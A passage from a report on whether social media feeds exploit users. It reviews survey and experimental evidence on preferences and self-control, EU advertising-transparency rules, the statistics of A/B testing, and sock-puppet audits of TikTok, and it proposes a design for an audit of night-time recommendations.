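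Students on average wanted map apps to go on existing, which suggests that their answers about social media didn't come from a general dislike of technology companies or of people staring at phones. Selection is a bigger worry, since only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part. Those who refused probably like the platforms more, although 39 per cent of the Instagram users who refused also said they would prefer a world without it. Brookings' *Product market traps in social media*, a summary of the research, reports that the amount for TikTok rises from $24 to $43 when students who don't use it are included.

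A trap is evidence that a platform's existence goes against many users' interests, but not that its ranking exploits them. Ranking could make a trap worse, for example by favouring posts about events that everyone else seems to have attended. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes a theoretical study in which platforms gain from increasing the pressure to keep up, because it enlarges the network, although it harms users.

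### Comparing engagement with what users say they want

Surveys about individual posts come closer to testing the ranking itself. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said of each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

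Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets ranked by engagement to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, so the ranking clearly conflicted with their preferences only on politics. Tweets in the ranked feed also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and readers felt worse about that side afterwards.

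However, someone can want every tweet in a session and still regret the session, and ratings of single tweets would not reveal that regret.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted to see. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the loss of tweets from the other side. A platform would have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, so its results could differ.

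No one has published an independent replication of the preference result. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) studies which accounts Twitter's ranking made visible, but it uses the same data. An audit by Bouchaud and colleagues also found that the ranking favoured emotional tweets, but it did not establish whether people wanted them.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested the effects of basing recommendations on people's ideal preferences. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" and how much they "ideally" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and trained models to predict both answers. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles and then received one recommendation from the remaining ten. Some received a recommendation based on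 their predicted actual preferences, others received one based on their predicted ideal preferences, and the rest received a random one. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed, with ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Article chosen for actual preference | Article chosen for ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
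| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

A company running this as an ordinary engagement test would have picked the version in the first column. The version in the second column did better on every measure of whether the reading was worthwhile, though people enjoyed it less. They were slightly more willing to return, but for a business that sells advertisements, that may not make up for losing nearly a quarter of the clicks, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone came back. People may also name articles as their ideal because the articles are respectable, and call reading them time well spent for the same reason.

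### Does continued use reveal a preference?

Platforms can answer these criticisms by pointing out that users stay even though they are free to leave. This argument relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they value.

An earlier Facebook study gives this argument some support. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) describes an experiment, published in 2020, in which Allcott and other researchers paid people to stay off Facebook for four weeks. Participants who stayed off became happier and less anxious. Before the break, half of the participants would have accepted $100 or less to leave for four weeks. Afterwards, the typical participant still wanted about $86 to stay off for another month. They may have stuck close to their first answer, or disliked being out of step with their friends. But they may also have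 valued things that questions about mood don't capture, such as knowledge of politics, which was lower among those who had left.

Dollar figures like these depend heavily on how the question is asked. In Sunstein's survey, the typical Facebook user would pay only $5 a month to use the platform but wanted $99 a month to stop. He suspects the low figure is partly a protest against being charged for something free. The high figure may also mislead, since people naming a price for giving something up may not think about what else they could do with the money.

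Revealed preference also shows only that people who stay on a platform prefer staying to leaving by themselves, which is true even of people who are trapped there because others stay. It doesn't show that they want every hour they spend on it. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American social media users. They also cite estimates that individual platforms provide users with between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. Both can be right, because people may benefit greatly from an app overall and still be better off without their last 20 minutes on it each night.

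The argument also relies on only some of people's choices. Someone who sets a limit on their use on Sunday and tries to get around it on Monday has made two choices, but engagement data include only the second.

### Whether "addiction" is the right word

In economics, addiction means habit formation combined with self-control problems, and the limit and bonus experiment found both. A psychiatric diagnosis requires more. The DSM-5, the main American diagnostic manual, recognises gambling disorder, in which people have difficulty controlling their gambling and continue despite harmful consequences. It has no equivalent entry for social media, and researchers disagree about how to define such a disorder.

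The survey in Allcott and colleagues' brief helps explain the doubts, because so many participants met the criterion for moderate addiction that it can't pick out those who are ill. On the researchers' scale, 84 per cent often or always had at least one experience classed as moderate addiction, such as checking the phone on waking, and 41 per cent had one classed as severe. Yet only 19 per cent thought their smartphone made their life worse.

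A feed can work against the considered preferences of people who have no disorder, so a claim that it exploits its users doesn't depend on whether they are clinically addicted. Evidence that people use an app more than they would like also doesn't show that they have a clinical addiction.

### What a small average can hide

An average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations from leaving a platform could arise in very different ways. Each of these invented populations has that average.

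| Population | Effect of leaving | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone improves by 0.06 | 0.06 |
| B | 6% improve by 1, the rest don't change | 0.06 |
| C | 12% improve by 1, 6% get worse by 1, the rest don't change | 0.06 |

Hardly anyone in population A would notice the difference, but in population B a platform with 100 million users would be seriously harming six million of them. A trial can't show directly which population it has sampled, because each person either leaves the platform or stays, and researchers can't observe both outcomes for the same person. They can compare the unhappiest people in the two groups, or name in advance the subgroups they expect to suffer most. In the 2025 deactivation study, the Facebook effect was larger among people over 35 and the Instagram effect among women aged 18 to 24, but Allcott and colleagues had not specified those comparisons in advance.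 If a team tests 20 subgroups with no real effect, it will find one "significant" result on average at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The small average effect therefore leaves population B possible, but anyone who believes in it still has to identify the six per cent who are harmed.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, gives other reasons why small effects don't settle whether social media harms its users. Trials measure the effects of quitting, but the public worries about what joining does to teenagers. A girl who has learned to compare herself with influencers may go on doing so after she quits. The trials also usually last only weeks, though people are exposed to social media for years. A person who quits still lives among friends who haven't, so the trial can't remove any harm that comes from everyone being online. Felton doesn't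 conclude that social media caused the decline in American teenagers' mental health, and lists many researchers who doubt it, including the psychologist Candice Odgers. A longer trial might also find a smaller effect, if the pleasure of quitting wears off.

International comparisons don't settle the question either. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), in *World Happiness Report 2026*, note that young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than 15 years ago. Elsewhere, young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is just as common. SDSN's summary of the same report, *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), links platforms that run on algorithmically curated content to lower wellbeing and platforms built for social connection to higher wellbeing. This pattern could arise because ranked feeds do harm or because unhappy people choose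 to watch more of them.

New trials address some of these gaps. Yorkshire & Humber ARC's *World first trial to reduce teen social media use launches in Bradford* announces a six-week trial with 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, due to begin in autumn 2026. An app will cap one group's daily use. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial*, the researchers will randomise clusters of pupils instead of individuals. Felton recommends this design because friends then cut down together. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, plan an experiment that includes countries outside the United States and Western Europe, after pilots with 894 people in three countries. ICTbusiness' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions* reports results from a smaller British pilot, in which teenagers in 309 households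 spent a month with a 15-minute limit per app, an overnight curfew or some apps removed. All three groups reported better sleep and concentration, but participants knew what they were testing.

### Measures that an audit could use

An audit needs a measure that changes when the ranking changes and that a company can't improve without serving its users better. The time people spend beyond their own limits is a good candidate. A platform could randomly assign users to two rankings and compare how often users in each group exceed a limit they set earlier. This test takes few resources, and the users themselves define what counts as too much.

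The company could also improve this number by hiding the limit tool or suggesting generous limits, so an auditor would have to prescribe how the platform offers it. The auditor would also have to decide how hard a limit is to override. Apple's and Google's built-in tools generally let people override a limit at once. Allcott and colleagues randomly gave some participants a delay of two, five or twenty minutes before they could continue, on the theory that temptation often fades quickly. If someone still asks to continue after a short delay, that is better evidence than an immediate override that they really want more time.

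Asking people to predict their use is even easier, but it misses most of the problem because people who know they will watch too much predict it correctly. In the limit experiment, the control group underestimated its future use by only 4 per cent, far less than the 31 per cent of use that the researchers attribute to poor self-control. An auditor should therefore ask people how much time they would like to spend.

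Surveys about posts are affordable. Milli and colleagues needed only 806 people and did not need Twitter's cooperation. A company that runs its own survey can choose whom to ask, when and in what words, and may get flattering answers. Auditors should also ask about whole sessions, preferably the next day, to identify people who liked each clip but regret the session as a whole.

Average wellbeing matters more than any of these but is a poor target for routine audits. Suppose a change in ranking has a tenth of the effect of leaving Facebook, or 0.006 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold, a simple experiment would need about 436,000 people in each group to answer the survey. Deactivation studies are also expensive. The payments offered in the 2025 study would have come to about $2 million if everyone had complied, and the result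 applies to the whole platform. Asking students what they would pay to be rid of TikTok also evaluates the platform as a whole. Their answers can inform a decision about whether to restrict a platform, but an auditor can't use them to determine which of two rankings is worse.

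## Why exploitation by curation is harder to detect than advertising

An auditor who has chosen a measure still needs something to inspect. A misleading advertisement has a buyer and a message that an investigator can compare with the facts, but a feed that exploits its users may contain no misleading items.

Suppose two people receive the same 60 clips of football, cooking and kittens. One gets them at lunchtime with the best clips first, and stops after ten minutes when they become dull. The other gets them at 1 a.m., in an order that a model has learned will keep this person watching, and sees all 60. If the second feed is exploiting its user, it does so through order and timing. A real feed can also select different clips for each person. A moderator who checked the clips one by one would approve them all, because no single clip shows how the feed selected, ordered or timed it.

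### What viewers and investigators can see

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on the duties of online platforms, lets people learn much more about an advertisement than about a recommendation. It defines an advertisement as a message that a platform is paid to promote. The table compares what the law requires for each. Only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must keep the public record of advertisements.

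| | Paid advertisement | Run of recommended clips |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Named with the advertisement, along with the payer if different | None |
| Message | Usually to buy, vote or sign up | None that the clips share |
| Label | Must be visible as the advertisement appears | None |
| Reason for showing it to this person | Main criteria, accessible from the advertisement | General ranking criteria, in the terms and conditions |
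| Public record | Searchable repository, until a year after the last showing | None |

Adding recommended clips to the repository would not solve the problem, because the two people in the example would have identical entries. A useful record would have to include what each person saw, in what order and when, which would expose their private viewing. It would also be enormous, since the Chinese platform that ran the sleep-reminder experiment shows 400 million people 400 videos each a day, or 160 billion showings in total.

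The advertising repositories have serious gaps too. *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), by the Austrian research institute ÖIAT, checked those of Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat against 13 criteria and found that none fully complied with the DSA. Google's allows searches only by advertiser or web address, which makes it hard to find, for example, all advertisements for diet pills. Most of the advertisements the testers saw on Snapchat were missing from its repository. TikTok made binding commitments in December 2025 to improve its repository within two to twelve months, but had implemented none of them by April 2026. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over its repository (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026).

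Even so, a flawed repository gives investigators a starting point. *Advertising Transparency Under the EU Digital Services Act* (Prescott, 2026) describes how Amazon and the operators of Pornhub and XVideos failed to persuade EU courts to suspend the duty to publish one. Amazon argued that the repository would reveal its most effective advertising strategies to competitors, which suggests that the information is valuable.

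### Obstacles to detection

Users can't see what another ranking would have shown them at the same moment, so they have nothing to compare their feed with. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, but that version doesn't show users what a personalised feed would look like if the company had tuned it to something other than engagement. Researchers who recruit real users have a similar problem, according to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), because they can't see how the feed would have responded if the same person had a different viewing history.

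Personalisation also makes it harder for people to discover a tactic by talking to each other. Many shoppers know why prices end in 99 cents, because everyone sees such prices and journalists have explained the trick. Cohen argues that public discussion is much less likely to expose a tactic tailored to one person. Users who compare their feeds expect differences, so these wouldn't look suspicious.

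Investigators find it hard to generalise from one feed to another. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests with artificial accounts and found the results sensitive to small changes in the simulated user's interests and actions. Much had also changed in the three years since the original studies. Even the company may not know what its users experience. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who points out that firms using personalised marketing may generate too many versions to monitor or to recover later on request, and the same is likely true of feeds.

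Some effects build up too slowly for anyone to notice. If someone who watches for an hour a day increases their use by 2 per cent, they watch for an extra 72 seconds a day, which is well within normal daily variation but adds up to more than seven hours over a year. Someone whose bedtime slips by a minute a week will go to bed almost an hour later after a year, though no single night seemed different from the one before. Carroll and colleagues expect manipulation over long periods to be harder to detect and measure than one-step tricks such as clickbait.

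Users also swipe to each clip themselves, so people who stay up too late are likely to blame their own lack of discipline and unlikely to complain to a regulator. The platform's logs appear to support this view because they record a series of voluntary actions. Asking users can produce the opposite error. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system has changed their behaviour may itself prompt them to say yes.

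Finally, an investigator who obtains the company's internal documents may find no instruction to exploit anyone. People write the brief for an advertising campaign, choose its audience and approve the result. A ranking team may have been told only to increase watch time, and the model learns from data which recommendations do that. The lack of an explicit instruction can weaken a legal case because courts treat intent as key evidence, even though most American laws against deceptive trade practices don't require proof of it, as Carroll and colleagues note, again drawing on Willis. Internal documents may still show whether staff noticed that a ranking was harming users, and what they did about it.

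### How many users a test needs

A randomised experiment, which companies call an A/B test, provides the missing comparison by giving one group of users the alternative ranking. Whether it can detect an effect depends on how many people take part.

Suppose a new ranking raises average daily use by δ, and σ is the standard deviation of daily use, a measure of how much it varies between people. With n users in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of σ√(2/n). At the usual 5 per cent level, researchers count a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing that threshold, known as 80 per cent power, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting δ equal to 2.8 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

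n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

*All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) calls this a widely adopted rule of thumb. If the standard deviation equals the average (say, both are 60 minutes), detecting a 2 per cent rise requires 16/0.02² = 40,000 users per group.

| Rise in daily use | Users needed per group |
|---|---|
| 18% | about 500 |
| 10% | 1,600 |
| 5% | 6,400 |
| 2% | 40,000 |
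| 1% | 160,000 |
| 0.2% | 4,000,000 |

A platform with 100 million daily users can test for a 2 per cent rise in one day, using fewer than one in a thousand of them. An outside panel of 1,000 people, split into two groups of 500, can reliably detect only a rise of about 18 per cent or more. If the true rise were 2 per cent, the panel would get a significant result about 6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than if there were no effect. Those results would also be misleading, because a measured difference would have to be at least 12 per cent, six times the true effect, to count as significant, and nearly one in five would show a fall instead of a rise.

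Outsiders can improve their chances by measuring each person's use before the experiment and adjusting for it. If earlier use has a correlation of 0.9 with later use, the number of people needed for the 2 per cent test falls to 7,600 per group, which is still far more than 500. Outsiders would also need some way to change the ranking.

Even a platform can miss an effect on a minority of its users. Suppose the new ranking raises use by 2 per cent, but only among the tenth of users who are online after midnight, and these people use the app about as much as everyone else. The average effect is then 0.2 per cent, and a test on all users needs four million per group to detect it. A test on only the late-night users would need 40,000 per group, but analysts would have to think of examining them separately. A one-day test also can't detect effects that take weeks to develop.

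The effects of advertising can be harder to measure than those of curation. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 large field experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. They found that the standard deviation of individual sales is commonly ten times the average, so detecting a 2 per cent rise in sales would take four million people per group. The median confidence interval for the return on a campaign was more than 100 percentage points wide, so an estimated return of 20 per cent might mean anything from a loss of 30 per cent to a gain of 70 per cent. Advertisements are easy to find, but even the advertiser may not know whether they worked. A company that runs a feed can easily measure a change in use that outsiders have no way of noticing.

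### Heavy use and bad sleep

Researchers who can't run an experiment may instead compare people who use feeds a lot with people who use them little. Heavy users may sleep worse even if the recommender isn't the cause, as an invented population of 1,000 people illustrates. In this population, 200 people have insomnia, and all of them sleep badly. Among the other 800, 10 per cent sleep badly however much they use the feed.

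| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| People with insomnia | 120 | 80 |
| People without insomnia | 160 | 640 |
| People who sleep badly | 136 of 280 (49%) | 144 of 720 (20%) |

Suppose a feed affects nobody's sleep. Its heavy users could still be more than twice as likely to sleep badly, because people with insomnia are awake at night and pass the time on their phones. This is confounding, in which a third factor influences both things researchers are comparing. Stress, depression and night shifts could produce the same correlation. A larger sample would only make the misleading figure more precise.

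A researcher who knew which people had insomnia could compare heavy and light users separately among those with and without it, and the difference in sleep would disappear. But no survey measures every possible confounder. Even if heavy use does cause bad sleep, the ranking may not be responsible, since people also stay up for messages from friends or because the feed has no end.

A feed that looks designed to keep someone with insomnia awake may only have adapted to their existing habit of staying up late. Researchers could compare people who have different rankings but spend the same number of hours on the app. But if a ranking harms sleep by making people watch for longer, that comparison removes the effect the researchers are looking for.

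### Hidden advertisements and visible design

Some advertising is hidden too. The DSA's definition of an advertisement requires payment to the platform, so it doesn't cover a video in which a brand pays an influencer to praise its product. Platforms must give creators a way to declare such content, but many creators don't use it consistently. European authorities checked the posts of 576 influencers and found that 97 per cent published commercial content but only 20 per cent systematically disclosed it, according to *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities finds that online influencers rarely...*, from ICPEN, an international network of consumer protection authorities.

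Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested how TikTok distributes this kind of marketing. They ran three pairs of artificial accounts in Germany for an hour a day over ten days. Each pair had one account aged 16 or 17 and one aged 20 or 21, with the same interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. They identified 1,346 advertisements of all kinds, and 56 per cent had no label.

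The DSA bans platforms from targeting advertisements at minors by profiling them, and TikTok seemed to comply. The teenage accounts received 28 advertisements sold by TikTok, compared with 515 for the adult accounts, and those 28 did not consistently match the teenagers' interests. But 92 per cent of the influencer and brand marketing shown to the teenage beauty account was about beauty, compared with 6 per cent for the other two teenage accounts.

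Solarova and colleagues regard this as profiling that the law fails to cover. However, the accounts had watched, liked and saved videos on their topic, so the feed would have shown them more such videos whether or not anyone had paid for them. The audit didn't compare paid and unpaid videos within the same feed, so it can't show that TikTok targets marketing differently from other videos. But a teenager interested in beauty receives advertising closely matched to that interest either way.

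The researchers could find unlabelled advertisements because the videos contained evidence such as a discount code or a product endorsement. They used an AI model that examined three frames from each video and was correct about 90 per cent of the time in a check of 113 videos. No model could detect from the frames of a kitten clip that a feed had chosen it because the viewer was tired, since the video doesn't show why it was chosen.

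Users may also be unable to tell why they are shown a labelled advertisement. Cohen discusses "dark posts", targeted posts that help hide the intent behind them. A repository may show an advertisement's content without explaining how it was targeted. According to ÖIAT, Google's repository shows whether an advertiser used demographic characteristics but not whether these included age or gender. A gambling company could label its advertisements correctly and still exploit people by showing them the advertisements at hours when they feel low. This would be as hard to detect as the same tactic in a feed.

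By contrast, anyone can see that a feed has infinite scroll, that the next video starts automatically or that an app sends notifications. Measuring how much these features increase use takes an experiment, but a regulator doesn't need one to establish that they exist.

### What is hidden and what is tolerated

Much of what critics object to is already public. Platforms say they rank by predicted engagement, and X has published the weight it gives to each second of viewing. Regulators know that most influencers don't consistently label their advertising. These practices continue because the law allows them, enforcement is weak or slow, or many users like the result. Better detection would do little to stop them.

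The public can't see whether a feed exploits tiredness. To find out, someone would have to compare what the feed shows similar people when they are tired and when they are rested, then test whether the difference keeps tired people watching longer than they want to. Artificial accounts can imitate a tired person's behaviour, but they can't show how a tired person would respond. The company could investigate this with its own users, but if it hasn't, it may not know either.

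Outsiders cannot see how a ranking change affects total or late-night use, but the company can easily measure it. If its analysts find that a new ranking raises use after midnight by 2 per cent, and the company launches the ranking without asking whether those users wanted to stay up, it has tolerated a risk that its users cannot see.

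## Audits carried out from outside the platform

Researchers without access to a platform's data can test its feed from outside. They can run artificial accounts, ask real users to share their records, reorder the feed in users' browsers, or try to infer from people's behaviour what kind of recommender they have been using. Artificial accounts give researchers the most control, but they can't show how a feed affects people.

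### Artificial accounts

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create accounts, program them to behave in a fixed way and record what the platform shows them. The simplest design uses pairs of accounts with the same location, device and schedule. One account likes football videos, for example, while the other only scrolls. If their feeds differ more than the feeds of two accounts that only scroll, the likes probably caused the extra difference.

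Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, showed why an audit needs a control pair of accounts that behave identically. In the summer of 2021 they ran 39 scenarios on TikTok's website, most of them about 20 times. In 11 scenarios both accounts only scrolled, and their feeds still differed in 66 to 70 per cent of posts. Without these control pairs, they could have mistaken randomness for personalisation.

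Following a creator changed the feed most. Liking videos and watching them for longer also changed it, but the paper is inconsistent about which mattered more. Its abstract ranks liking second, while its concluding results put watch time slightly ahead. The audit is now mainly of historical interest because it tested the website as it was in 2021.

Kaplan and colleagues made the comparison tighter by copying accounts so that they start from the same viewing history. To check that the copying worked, they had one account watch cooking videos, copied it four times and requested the next 200 videos for each account without reporting any viewing back to TikTok. The original and its copies received statistically indistinguishable amounts of cooking videos, and far more than three fresh accounts did. If researchers then make two copies behave differently, any lasting difference between the feeds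 is good evidence of the effect of that behaviour, though not of how many real users behave that way.

### Tests for rabbit holes

Amnesty International's tests of TikTok are the best-known sock-puppet audits of harmful content. One of them, *Driven Into the Darkness* (2023), used 40 automated accounts registered as 13-year-olds, half in the United States and half in Kenya. Each ran for about an hour a day over ten days. An account watched a video twice if its description contained a term from a list, and skipped it otherwise. Some accounts had a list of 150 terms related to mental health, some had 480 general terms such as "comedy", and some had both lists. Another group started with the mental health terms and switched halfway through to 64 terms linked to more extreme content.

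Between the fifth and eighth days, videos with a mental-health term made up 40 to 55 per cent of the feed for the American accounts interested only in mental health. Reviewers also classified a sample of 540 videos shown to American and Kenyan accounts with that interest. They judged 17 per cent of the videos from the first day potentially harmful, and 44 per cent of those from the tenth.

The "potentially harmful" category was broad, and nearly half of the videos in it showed people describing their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. About 4 per cent of the whole sample glamorised or trivialised such problems, or encouraged or announced self-harm or suicide. A stream of sad videos may still harm a depressed teenager even if each one is acceptable on its own. This was Amnesty's concern, but the audit didn't measure anyone's mood.

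Accounts that watched both general and mental-health videos, however, did not fall into a rabbit hole, and mental-health terms appeared in less than 1 per cent of their American feeds. When the American accounts in the last group switched to the more extreme terms, the share of mental-health videos in their feeds fell. Amnesty says this was probably because fewer than 1 per cent of the videos the accounts received matched the new list, so they had little to react to.

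Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) repeated the test in France. A researcher ran three accounts by hand, again registered as 13-year-olds, and rewatched anything about sadness or mental health. Within 20 minutes, all three feeds were almost entirely mental-health videos, and within three hours, each had included videos expressing suicidal thoughts. The accounts never liked or shared the sad videos, according to Northeastern University, whose researchers analysed the tests.

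The team then copied parts of one account's history into automated accounts. When sad videos that the account had watched made up 4.9 per cent of the copied history, almost 13 per cent of the next recommendations were sad. At 7.6 per cent, the figure rose to 16 per cent. Amnesty treats this as amplification, since the share of sad videos in the recommendations was more than twice their share in the history. But the original account had skipped everything unrelated to sadness or mental health, so the feed was also responding to the only interest the account had shown. The automated tests used 12 accounts, which Amnesty acknowledges is a small sample.

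Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran a larger audit with 68 accounts in the United States. They used a language model to select which videos each account watched, based on the video's description and a transcript of its sound. In one part of the audit, 32 accounts began by watching 25 videos on a single divisive topic. For the next 15 days they watched videos that matched their topic and point of view, as well as any cooking videos that appeared.

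| Starting topic (eight accounts each) | Videos on that topic over 15 days |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Cooking eventually took over the feeds of the first three groups. Politics made up roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the last group's feed for most of the test. Pecher and colleagues argue that popularity can't fully explain the difference, because hashtags about vaccines are about as popular as those about US politics. TikTok may therefore suppress topics associated with misinformation, although researchers can't tell from the audit whether it has a rule to do so.

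These results and those from Amnesty's mixed accounts suggest that a second interest can prevent a rabbit hole, depending on the topic. Accounts with only one interest therefore don't represent the average user well, though they may represent someone who is absorbed in one subject.

### Obstacles and objections

Most people use TikTok on a phone, but most early audits tested the website, which lacked some of the app's features. To audit the app, Kaplan and colleagues ran it on simulated Android phones and bypassed the protection that stops outsiders from reading its traffic. They also had to reproduce the coded signatures that TikTok attaches to each request. Few civil society groups could do this, and an update to the app could stop the method from working.

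Platforms also try to detect and remove bots. TikTok disabled 9 of Amnesty's 20 Kenyan accounts before the 2023 test ended, possibly because they used a service that disguised their location. Only two of the Kenyan accounts in the group that switched terms remained active, and one of them, which showed a strong rabbit-hole effect, largely determined the group's average. Pecher and colleagues lost no accounts, but they note that TikTok may treat new accounts differently from established ones.

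The legality of these audits is also uncertain. Boeker and Urman read TikTok's terms of service as banning automated collection only for commercial purposes. Pecher and colleagues accept that their bots may have broken the terms, but argue that the EU's Digital Services Act permits this for research on systemic risks.

The recommender can change during a test. Boeker and Urman saw sharp drops in the difference between paired feeds, usually around weekends. They suspected software updates but could not confirm this, and adjusted their figures for the drops. Running the compared groups at the same time is safer, because an update then affects both, but the findings can still go out of date. Pecher and colleagues found in January 2026 that four accounts interested equally in both sides of US politics received mostly left-leaning videos, whereas earlier audits had found that TikTok favoured right-leaning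 ones. The algorithm may have changed, or more left-leaning videos may have been popular that month.

Platforms object that artificial accounts don't behave like people. TikTok said Amnesty's 2025 method produced a predetermined outcome, according to *Amnesty France Files DSA Complaint Accusing TikTok of Steering Teens Into Self‑Harm* on the news summary site Particle.news. The company has a point about prevalence. Hardly any teenager rewatches every sad video and skips everything else, so an audit using accounts that do can't show how many teenagers get similar feeds.

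The objection that test accounts are unlike most users' accounts is weaker when an audit tests safeguards. TikTok had told European regulators that it takes measures to prevent concentrated displays of content on topics such as sadness and hopelessness. Testing whether those measures work requires an account that would receive such a concentration without them, even if most users' accounts would not.

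TikTok responded to the European Commission's preliminary findings on rabbit holes by saying that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, as quoted in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026). Kaplan and colleagues found that the "Not Interested" button reduced content on a topic significantly more than skipping did in three of five runs for cooking, three of five for fitness and four of five for sports betting. They add that even a statistically significant reduction may be smaller than a real user expects.

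### An audit for night-time exploitation

None of these audits compared different hours. In 2023 Amnesty International considered the time of day a likely input to TikTok's ranking and tried to keep it the same across groups. An audit for night-time exploitation would vary it deliberately:

1. Build one viewing history and copy it into every account.
2. Randomly assign half the accounts to run at 1 p.m. and half at 1 a.m., on the same dates and in the same place.
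3. Have every account follow one viewing rule, such as watching cliffhanger clips to the end and skipping everything else after a second.
4. Record 100 videos per account and classify them without knowing the hour.
5. Compare the share of cliffhangers in the two groups.

Suppose cliffhangers make up 20 per cent of the feed by day, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 25 per cent at night. If every video were independent of the others, the number needed in each group would be

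n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and 2.8 is the number of standard errors used in the previous section. This gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 videos.

Videos from one account aren't independent, because a feed that happens to pick up a taste for cliffhangers early will keep supplying them. Statisticians measure this with the intra-account correlation, ρ, which is 0 if accounts differ only by chance and 1 if every account receives all cliffhangers or none. With m videos per account, the number of videos needed becomes

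1,090 × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If ρ is 0.05, the underlying share of cliffhangers typically varies by about 9 percentage points between accounts that follow the same rule. That is plausible given Amnesty's 2023 test, in which five American accounts had the same instructions. Most of them had days when more than 60 per cent of their videos were about mental health, while one never reached 45 per cent. With 100 videos per account, the audit needs 1,090 × 5.95, or about 6,500 videos per group.

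| Videos per account | Videos needed per group | Accounts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,400 | 96 |
| 100 | 6,500 | 65 |
| 200 | 11,900 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 55,500 | 56 |

Collecting more videos from the same accounts soon stops helping, and the audit would need at least 55 accounts per group no matter how many videos were collected. At 100 videos per account, it needs 130 accounts in total. Pecher and colleagues used 68, and an audit of X during the 2024 US election, cited in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used 120.

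Published audits often ignore the correlation (ρ) between videos shown to the same account. Kaplan and colleagues combined two accounts with 200 videos each and treated them as 400 independent videos. If ρ were 0.05, those 400 would carry only as much information as about 37 independent ones. Their finding that "Not Interested" reduces cooking videos would still pass their significance threshold, but the smaller effect of skipping would not. If ρ were 0.01, both would pass. ρ is probably lower for copied accounts than for separately trained ones. The researchers also repeated their main experiments five times per topic, which protects against this problem better than collecting many videos from each account.

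Copying could also reduce the number of accounts needed for the night-time audit. Kaplan and colleagues' method of requesting videos without reporting any viewing would let researchers sample the same account at both hours. If each account's tendency to be shown cliffhangers stayed constant over the day, it would cancel out of the comparison, and about 11 accounts might be enough. But this would capture only the videos TikTok had ready at each hour, not how the feed responds over a long session.

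Classification errors can also distort an audit's results. The language model that Kaplan and colleagues used missed about a fifth of cooking videos. If a classifier missed a fifth of cliffhangers at both hours, a true rise from 20 to 25 per cent would look like a rise from about 16 to 20, and the audit would need about a third more videos to detect it. If the classifier missed more cliffhangers by day than at night, the audit could show a difference where there was none.

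People upload different videos at different hours, so a rise at 1 a.m. could come from a change in the supply of new clips, even if the ranking doesn't use the time of day. Counting only videos that are at least a day old would reduce this problem. Finding no rise wouldn't clear the platform either. ByteDance's music recommender, described earlier, relies on what each listener has played at that hour before, and accounts that behave identically at all hours would give such a system no differences between hours to learn from. These accounts also wouldn't swipe more slowly at night, as a tired person might.

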